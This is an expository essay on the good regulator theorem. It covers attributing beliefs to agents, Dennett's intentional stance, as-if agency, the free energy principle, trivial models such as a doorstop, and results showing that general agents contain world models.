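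Suppose that each visit to the patch with the food has a 1% chance of finding nothing. The animal starts at this patch with a full reserve. At the first failure, its reserve drops to 1 and the agent switches to the other patch, as it does after every miss. There is no food there, so the reserve drops to 0, which is fatal. The first failure comes on the 100th visit on average, and the reserve runs out one step later, so the animal lasts 101 steps on average. Its chance of still being in the good set is about 91% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

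The published theorem does not cover this environment, because the environment is not deterministic. The possibilistic version does cover it, but there is no regulating set. The first round of deletion removes all four states with a reserve of 1, because the next visit may fail or is certain to fail, which would empty the reserve. The second round removes all four states with a full reserve, because each can lead to a reserve of 1. No states are left, so no consistent beliefs about this environment make the agent a subjective good regulator.

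An observer could still attribute to the agent the old model, in which the patch with the food never fails. Under R₆, the agent's beliefs are then true until the first failure. If that failure happens on the left, the agent moves to tryR and believes that the food is on the right or that the reserve is full. But the food is on the left and the reserve is 1, the only situation in the good set that this belief excludes.

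A larger reserve helps the animal live longer, but the theorem still doesn't apply to it. If a full reserve is 3 instead of 2, the animal survives a failure as long as its next visit to the correct patch succeeds, and it lasts 10,200 steps on average. There is no regulating set, because a long enough run of misses can empty a reserve of any size.

A more general result explains why the regulating set disappears. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems whose next state depends continuously on the current state and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent of one another, and the set of safe states is compact (closed and bounded). The paper proves that the safe set contains a non-empty compact set that no possible disturbance can make the system leave if and only if some starting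 state has a positive probability of staying safe forever. From anywhere in the good set, the noisy forager has at least a 1% chance of running out within two steps, so its chance of surviving forever is zero and no such compact set exists.

Under these conditions, the possibilistic version can apply even if permanent success is uncertain, as long as its probability is above zero. Suppose the patch with the food can fail only until the animal has fed ten times. An animal that starts there with a full reserve then survives forever with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The states after the tenth feed include a regulating set, so an observer can attribute beliefs to the animal from then on, but not before.

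Wu and colleagues can also give guarantees for starting states outside such a set. They compute a set that the system cannot leave, which requires knowing the possible disturbances but not their probabilities. They then use samples of the disturbances to certify that the system will probably reach this set safely within a fixed number of steps. The original noisy forager has no such set to reach.

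As in the card-drawing example, one could make the environment deterministic by specifying every future failure in the starting state. Regulating sets would then contain only starting states from which the animal never meets a failure. The observer would therefore have to interpret the agent as certain that the food patch will never fail, even though the probability of such a starting state is zero.

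Other theorems tolerate imperfect regulation but use a different notion of model. Ruffini considers a fixed number of steps and measures the complexity of a record by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A regulator is good if the record of the world's output is less complex with the regulator on than with it off, by some number of bits Δ. Let M be the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. Starting from a prior that favours short programs, Ruffini proves that, given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

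C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this bound. A model here is information that the regulator shares with the world, and need not involve beliefs that change with each sensor value.

This criterion can also reward predictable failure, which Ruffini lists as a limitation of the 1970 theorem. Suppose the forager always visits the left patch when its agent is switched off, and the food is on the right. The reserve then goes 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, a record with a very short description. A working agent keeps the animal fed but can hardly make the record simpler. Ruffini advises choosing an output whose record is not trivially simple when the regulator is off.

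## What the observer contributes

The functions r, u and e describe how an agent and its environment change, and in principle anyone could check them by measurement. They don't determine what ought to happen, so Virgo and colleagues treat the goals and beliefs in their theorem as things an observer attributes to the agent. The observer has to choose which part of the world to call the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret it as succeeding.

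### Three choices

If the observer counts the energy reserve as part of the forager's body, the agent has beliefs only about the food. If the observer also counts the food as part of the agent, the environment has only one state, and the agent has nothing to be unsure about.

The good set G expresses a purpose that the observer has in mind. For a robot, that purpose might come from the designer's specification, and for an organism, from a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history. So far, the forager's goal has been keeping its reserve above zero, but an observer could decide that it is trying to keep the reserve full. The reserve is full (n = 2) in four coupled states. In two of them, the agent is about to visit the wrong patch, which would lower the reserve to 1, so deletion removes them and leaves R₂. The table compares this goal with the original one and with a goal that any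 state satisfies.

| Goal | Regulating sets | Largest regulating set | Weakest possible belief in tryL |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 3 | R₂ | {(L, 2)} |
| n ≥ 1 | 15 | R₆ | {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 2)} |
| None | 255 | All twelve states | All six environment states |

An observer who attributes a more demanding goal must therefore attribute stronger beliefs. Under R₆, the agent in tryL considers (L, 1) possible, so it can't be sure it is meeting the goal of a full reserve.

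The remaining choice is the regulating set R. With the original goal, R₆ gives an agent that is unsure where the food is, and R₂ gives one that is certain. If the observer sees the animal start at the wrong patch, the agent's belief under R₂ is false. This is a reason to prefer R₆, but not a conclusive one, because an agent can be certain and wrong.

### Dennett's stances and patterns

This way of thinking comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances one can take towards a system to predict it. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, one ignores these details and assumes that the system will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought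 to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as any object towards which one can successfully adopt this stance.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses the further question of whether the beliefs are real by comparing them to a pattern in a picture. The picture has 900 black and white dots, mostly in alternating runs of ten, with some dots flipped at random. It can be described by listing every dot, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

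Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. To predict its move from the physical stance, an observer would have to calculate the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. From the intentional stance, the observer only has to work out a good chess move. This prediction may occasionally be wrong, but it takes far less calculation, and Dennett thinks that we predict each other in the same way.

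Two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the long run, but their predictions sometimes differ, and each dismisses his own mistakes as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, since Brown and Jones make different predictions. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, takes beliefs to be structures in the brain, so on his view a good enough examination of the brain would settle the matter. Dennett doesn't rule this out but thinks it goes beyond the evidence.

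He doesn't accept every pattern, however. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on them.

### Making the stance formal

Simon McGregor's programme of "as-if" agency, which began with papers in 2016 and 2017, formalises the intentional stance mathematically. Roughly, a system is an *as-if agent*, relative to some theory of rationality, if its effects on its environment are the decisions that the theory recommends. This lets us study in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent without settling whether it truly is one.

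*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) sets out a version of this idea for cognitive scientists, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the full definitions and proofs. Unlike the good regulator theorem, this framework leaves out the system's internal states and describes only its *policy*, which gives the probability of each next action after any sequence of earlier actions and sensor values.

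A *teleo-environment* represents both beliefs and goals. It is a random process that receives actions and returns sensor values, and on each step it also produces a signal of either "success" or "nothing", which the agent never observes. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer may interpret the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success.

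Every policy is optimal for at least one teleo-environment, because all policies do equally well in one where success never happens. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a policy is *uniquely* optimal, so that the behaviour can be worked out from the attributed beliefs and goal. They prove that this is possible exactly when the policy is deterministic.

One half of the proof concerns policies that involve chance. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. One of them must do at least as well as the average, so the original policy can't be uniquely optimal.

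For the other half, they construct an environment in which any departure from a given deterministic policy lowers the probability of success. For example, suppose the forager's agent starts in tryL. On each step, a fair coin chooses between hit and miss, and success has an independent probability of 1/2. But if the agent ever departs from its usual rule of staying after a hit and switching after a miss, or starts at the wrong patch, success becomes impossible from the next step onwards. The original agent eventually succeeds with probability 1. An agent that starts on the right has only the first step's chance of 1/2. Departing from the rule later also lowers the probability, because there is always some chance that success hasn't happened yet.

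This interpretation would fit any deterministic device. McGregor and colleagues take the result as a challenge to the idea that one can tell agents from other systems by their behaviour.

They also study how the attributed beliefs should change over time. Suppose an agent needs only one success and has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell X from Y. Choosing A leaves its total probability of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. An optimal agent therefore chooses B and behaves as if it were certain of being in Y, although it is probably in X.

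McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding update rule *value-laden filtering*. The observer uses Bayes' rule to condition on the action, the sensor value and the supposition that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. They prove that an optimal policy remains optimal for the environment updated in this way. An observer who prefers ordinary Bayesian updating can instead change the original environment so that success occurs at most once. The agent then believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, but also that it has nothing left to gain there, and it behaves as before.

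The result can fail for agents with limited memory. In one version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver needs the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four. Once he has passed the first exit, he should always take the next, but he still tosses a coin, so the policy that was optimal at the start no longer is.

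### Are the beliefs real?

The case against realism is that two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same system without either being wrong. R₂ and R₆ give two such readings of the forager. Virgo and colleagues maintain that asking which interpretation is correct makes sense only if the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. If two engineers built identical foragers with different interpretations in mind, appealing to their intentions would give the machines different beliefs, although no test on the machines could tell them apart.

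Most attributions are inconsistent. The forager's agent has two states, and the observer can assign any of 64 sets of environment states to each, giving 4,096 possible belief maps. If the model is the true environment, the consistent maps correspond to the 256 forward-closed sets, counting the empty set. The other fifteen-sixteenths fail because of how the forager and its environment change, regardless of what the observer prefers. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor point out that one can in principle test whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine updates its state.

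The possible interpretations also depend on the agent. For the agent that never switches patches, 400 of the 4,096 maps are consistent, but the R₆ map is not. Under that map, the agent in stuckL would consider (R, 2) possible. After a miss it would have to consider (R, 1) possible, but it would still be in stuckL, where the map excludes (R, 1). Virgo and colleagues have facts like these in mind when they call the patterns behind an interpretation "real", citing Dennett.

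The fifteen readings also agree more than their number suggests. R₆ gives the weakest beliefs, so in every reading the agent in tryL rules out an empty reserve, and also rules out food on the right with a reserve of 1. Once the observer has fixed the boundary and the goal and taken the true environment as the model, they cannot choose a reading without these exclusions. With a false model, even these exclusions can disappear.

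Consistency is still a much weaker test than Dennett's, which counts a pattern as real because describing it is more efficient than listing the details. The forager's agent follows a rule that takes one line to state, and an interpretation with a six-state model and two sets of possibilities is a longer way to predict the same behaviour. The beliefs attributed to the agent rest on real regularities, but they don't make prediction more efficient, as Dennett argues human beliefs do when he defends their reality. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which identifies the permissible attributions but can't yet rank them by how natural or useful they are.

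"A good regulator theorem for embodied agents" mentions another way in which attributed beliefs fall short of human ones. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both are true in exactly the same situations. In the 2025 theorem, a belief is just a set of situations, so it can't capture this difference.

### Removing the observer

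Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways one might try to eliminate the observer. One is to study together every possible boundary, every goal and every valid way of achieving it, and they think category theory would be well suited to this. For the forager with its usual boundary and goal, the result would be the collection of all fifteen regulating sets. That collection doesn't depend on which set anyone prefers, but it no longer gives a single answer about what the agent believes.

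They also suggest scoring the choices numerically, but it is difficult to decide what to reward. A score for precise beliefs would favour R₂ over R₆, while a score for covering many starting states would favour R₆. Unless there were some independent reason for using a particular score, the observer would be choosing a score instead of choosing an interpretation.

A third approach is to look to biology for reasons to treat some choices as more fundamental. Autopoietic theory and *enactivism*, an approach to cognition that traces meaning to an organism's need to maintain itself, both give metabolic self-maintenance priority over other goals. Virgo and colleagues propose that the good set could be all states in which the system still exists. If an empty reserve kills the forager, this would make the goal n ≥ 1 rather than the stricter n = 2. But it would not settle the choice between R₂ and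 R₆, and one would still need to know what counts as the system before asking whether it exists.

The theorem's use of models may seem foreign to enactivism, which grew partly out of Ashby's work on viability and is usually wary of explaining behaviour by internal models. Virgo and colleagues reply that their models arise from the dynamics and are not used to explain the dynamics. They think that in biological cases such a model may be closer to the enactive notion of meaning than to a computational representation. The animal that includes its own reserve fits this description fairly well, since the food's location matters to the animal only because it affects the animal's survival.

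### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle also attributes beliefs to physical systems. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor compare their own approach with a version of the principle that divides a system into external, sensory, active and internal states, all of which vary continuously and are subject to random noise. This version assumes that the whole system has a stationary distribution and uses that distribution to construct a *synchronisation map* σ from internal states to external ones.

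Leaving out the active states, the construction works as follows. For each sensory state s, let f_M(s) be the average internal state that occurs with it and f_E(s) the average external state. Then

σ(μ) = f_E(f_M⁻¹(μ)).

The function σ maps an internal state μ to the average external state given the sensory state for which μ is the average internal state. Suppose that when an animal's skin is s degrees warmer than normal, a hormone is on average 2s units above normal and the air is on average 6s degrees warmer than normal. A hormone level 4 units above normal corresponds to s = 2, so σ maps it to air 12 degrees warmer than normal. The function exists only if each internal state being considered is the average for a single sensory state. The attributed belief is then a normal distribution centred on σ(μ).

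Like ψ(x), this belief about the agent's surroundings is a function of the agent's internal state. But σ comes from the statistics of the actual environment, so the observer has much less freedom. McGregor and colleagues note that work on the principle tends to look for one privileged belief, whereas they consider all permissible ones, including beliefs about environments very different from the real one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggest that an important idea behind the principle may be that the best model to attribute is the one closest to the true environment.

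The forager shows how much the stationarity assumption can matter. Wherever the coupled system starts, it ends up in (tryL, L, 2) or (tryR, R, 2) and stays there, so every stationary distribution assigns all the probability to these two states. An observer who derived beliefs from such a distribution would always find the agent certain of the food's location and of a full reserve, as under R₂. The uncertainty under R₆ comes from states that the system passes through at most once, which have probability 0 in the long run.

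Another difference is that the principle concerns approximate inference in continuous time, while the theorem concerns exact rules for sets of possibilities in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to remove some of the approximations and technical assumptions from a version of the principle that Friston published in 2019. They do not know whether their theorem has a precise relationship to it.

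## Trivial models and what would exclude them

The theorem covers every good regulator, including objects that hardly anyone would call agents. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job of holding a door open just by being there. The theorem implies that the doorstop has a model, though a trivial one.

### The doorstop

In the theorem's terms, the doorstop's sets of states X, actions A and sensor values S have one element each, so only the environment can change.

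Suppose the door can be shut, half open or wide open. A shut door stays shut, a draught blows a half-open door wide open, and the doorstop keeps a wide-open door from swinging back. The good set and the largest regulating set R both contain "half open" and "wide open". The doorstop has only one state, so the observer reads it as always believing that the door is half open or wide open.

To check that this belief is consistent, consider what happens after one step. Both possibilities lead to a wide-open door, so the exact posterior is {wide open}. This is a subset of the original belief, so the doorstop may keep that belief, although doing so discards, at every step, the information that the door must now be wide open. For any agent with a single state, action and sensor value, the exact posterior is the set of states reachable from R in one step. Consistency therefore requires only that R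 be forward-closed. Virgo and colleagues put the reasoning in the first person: I believe the state is in R, and I know that states in R lead only to states in R, so I can go on believing the same thing.

Even if the environment were far more complicated than a door, and R were an intricate set of its states, the belief would still never change. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial for this reason, and doubt it is worth taking seriously. The function e, which describes how the door moves when the doorstop is in place, also includes the doorstop's physical contribution. If another door stays open by itself and moves in the same way, a pebble in the corner of that room is an equally good regulator, with the same belief.

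The forager that always goes left also has a single fixed belief, part of which is that the food is on the left. Unlike the doorstop, it has a sensor with two possible values, but it has only one state, so it can't record what it senses.

### The detective

At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who searches for clues and talks to witnesses to rule out possibilities until only the culprit is left. They expect the theorem to give the detective a model that reflects real knowledge of the case. They don't formalise the example, but a small version is easy to construct.

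Suppose that one of three suspects, Ash, Birch and Cole, is guilty, and that a suspect's alibi fails exactly when that suspect is guilty. The goal is never to accuse an innocent person. The largest regulating set gives these beliefs:

| Detective's state | Action | Next state | Belief about the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | check Ash's alibi | "Ash" if it fails, "Ash cleared" if it holds | Ash, Birch or Cole |
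| Ash cleared | check Birch's alibi | "Birch" if it fails, "Cole" if it holds | Birch or Cole |
| Ash | accuse Ash | unchanged | Ash |
| Birch | accuse Birch | unchanged | Birch |
| Cole | accuse Cole | unchanged | Cole |

Each belief is the exact posterior given the clues so far, so this detective forgets nothing. If the detective must also succeed from the same starting state whoever is guilty, only this regulating set works, because the three possible starts determine all its other pairs. Under this requirement, the observer has no choice of beliefs once the boundary and goal are fixed and the model is the true environment.

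### Does this answer the counterexamples?

Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent between the doorstop and the detective. These agents respond to their environments to some extent, but also rely on the dynamics of their bodies and surroundings. For example, an observer can interpret the lamp-seeking vehicle as believing that it is somewhere it could have received its latest light readings. This belief changes as the vehicle moves, but the vehicle stores no information from earlier readings.

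Agents like these no longer contradict the claim that every good regulator has a model, because two wires can be enough for a model in this sense. But the people who built and analysed them were asking whether anything inside the agent stands for its surroundings, and the theorem doesn't address that. Even a doorstop has a model, so if we already know that an agent regulates successfully, we learn nothing more from knowing that it has one. Its particular beliefs are more informative, because a doorstop's beliefs stay constant while the detective's change with the evidence.

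Thobani calls this kind of argument a triviality worry: a definition covers so many cases that it no longer picks out what people cared about. One can respond by improving the definition, giving up the concept, or accepting that the concept is broader than it seemed. Virgo and colleagues in effect accept the broad concept. Thobani preferred to look for a better definition, but was criticising the 1970 theorem and the internal model principle in 2024, before Virgo and colleagues' theorem appeared.

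One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle's suspension spring. The height of the ground determines the length of the spring, and Thobani describes the terrain in a way that makes the spring meet the internal model principle's criteria for a model. But the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to simulate the path ahead.

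Another example has no such continuing contact. Waves on a beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays there, emitting radiation at regular intervals, which serves as a natural clock. The rock's location and clock together determine the height of every later wave, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly.

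The 2025 theorem also applies to this rock if the observer gives the rock a goal that every state satisfies. The observer can then interpret the rock as knowing the height of each wave. Unlike the doorstop's belief, these beliefs are precise and change at every step, but the rock does not act on them.

Thobani therefore suggests that in a genuine model, an agent uses some variables to predict others, and these predictions help explain its success. The agent may also need to be able to run the model without input from the world, though perhaps only partly. The forager partly meets this standard because its state guides its next visit, but it has no separate process that makes predictions. No theorem about *every* good regulator could require such a process, since doorstops succeed without one.

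Such a permissive theorem gives little support to claims about what agents must contain. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (Zhuravlev, 2026) applies it to "persistent observers", which are parts of the kind of evolving network that the Wolfram Physics Project takes to underlie spacetime. Zhuravlev argues that these observers satisfy the theorem's conditions and must therefore maintain internal models. Zhuravlev then adds a postulate and concludes that they must learn by natural gradient descent, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters.

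The theorem does not support this argument. It covers deterministic machines that stay within a good set, whereas Zhuravlev's network evolves nondeterministically and its observers must minimise the entropy of their prediction errors. More importantly, the learning rule needs a probabilistic model with adjustable parameters and a measure of loss. The theorem provides only sets of possibilities that an observer attributes to the agent, and those sets may never change. Zhuravlev's observers have a model with parameters only because Zhuravlev defines them that way.

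### What "intertwined" would have to mean

Baltieri and colleagues define a trivial model more formally, but they use their own notion of model, in which one system is a coarser copy of another. For systems without inputs, M is a trivial model of W if W consists of M and another system F, and M and F don't affect each other. For example, a clock is a trivial model of a room that contains the clock and an aquarium, because the clock gives no information about the fish. A system with one state is a trivial model of anything, since F can be the whole of W.

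This definition depends on how the modelled system divides into parts, not on how a controller works. The odd-even controller from the internal model principle tracks whether the phase of a disturbance is odd or even. If the disturbance has four phases, the model is not trivial, because two separate two-state systems together repeat within two steps and so can't reproduce a cycle of four. If the disturbance instead has six phases and still alternates between left and right, each phase corresponds to a remainder after division by 2 and a remainder after division by 3, which advance independently. The controller tracks only the first remainder, so its model is now trivial, although it cancels the disturbance as well as before.

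Virgo and colleagues say the detective has a nontrivial model because the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, meaning that it solves the task through complex feedback involving its internal state and the state of the environment. They don't define the term and think there is much more to say about it.

The foraging example shows that a definition could not refer only to the attributed beliefs. An agent could ignore its sensor and change patches after every visit, whether or not it finds food. If the animal starts with a full reserve, it eats at least every second step, so its reserve never falls below 1. R₆ is also a regulating set for this agent and gives it the same beliefs as the original agent, which switches only after a miss. To distinguish the two, a definition has to take into account how the agent's state depends on what it senses.

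Requiring the model to depend on the sensor doesn't exclude every trivial model either. Suppose someone glues a thermometer to the doorstop and counts its reading as part of the doorstop's state. The observer can now attribute up-to-date beliefs about the temperature to the doorstop, but these beliefs don't help to hold the door open. The table compares the agents so far. For both two-state foragers, the task is to keep the animal alive wherever the food is.

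| Agent | Can its beliefs change? | Does its sensor affect them? | Does its sensor affect its actions? | Could an agent without a sensor do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | no | no | no | yes |
| Forager that always goes left | no | no | no | yes |
| Alternating forager (R₆) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Doorstop with thermometer | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Forager that switches after a miss (R₆) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
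| Detective | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the detective's task makes sensing necessary. Without clues, a detective would make the same accusation whoever was guilty.

A definition would also have to specify which regulating set to use. Under R₂, the forager that switches after a miss never misses, so its beliefs stay constant throughout a run. The definition would have to handle the odd-even controller too. Once in step, that controller needs no feedback, so a measure of feedback alone would rate it as low as the doorstop, even though under the internal model principle, its ability to keep time by itself counts as having a model.

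### What stronger conclusions cost

Another way to exclude trivial models is to require the agent to succeed at more than one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and acts deterministically.

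A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition. The estimate P̂ satisfies

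|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 1/2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, for example, the error is at most about 0.075.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose that searching a certain patch turns up food with an unknown probability. The agent's goal is to bet on finding food either at most k times or more than k times, then search ten times and win the bet. If the probability is 0.7, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6, and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. The value of k at which it switches bets shows roughly how often the search succeeds. Longer series of searches give better estimates, so the error falls as n grows.

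A doorstop has only one action, so it can't place these bets. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent competent only at immediate goals. Their main theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, but the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

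Richens and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than that of Virgo and colleagues in one respect, because it recovers the environment's dynamics, which the observer in Virgo and colleagues' theorem already knows. But it doesn't concern beliefs about a hidden state, since the agent observes the environment's current state. Richens and colleagues also point out that their result doesn't establish that the agent uses its model, for instance to plan.

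Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomize their actions, provided δ is below 1/2, and reduces the number of goals required. Nayebi requires only low average regret, and excludes constant policies by assuming that each side of the bet is clearly the right one often enough. Yamin and colleagues decode an environment's dynamics from an agent's memory by assuming that the memory is good enough to predict how well the agent could do at extra goals that test what happens next.

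Ruffini doesn't require competence at many goals, but the doorstop is a problem for this approach too. In Ruffini's bound, Δ measures how much the regulator simplifies the world's output, and M measures how much information the regulator and the world share. Suppose that without the doorstop, a wind with no pattern pushes the door open or shut 1,000 times. Describing the door's movements then takes about 1,000 bits. With the doorstop, the door stays open, so Δ is close to 1,000. But M can't be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the doorstop, say 50.

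The bound then gives this pair of world and regulator a probability of at most about C · 2^(−950), although it is the pair that exists. The bound is still correct, because a prior that favours short programs makes a long, patternless wind extremely improbable. But in a world like this one, a large gap is poor evidence that the regulator contains much information about its surroundings.
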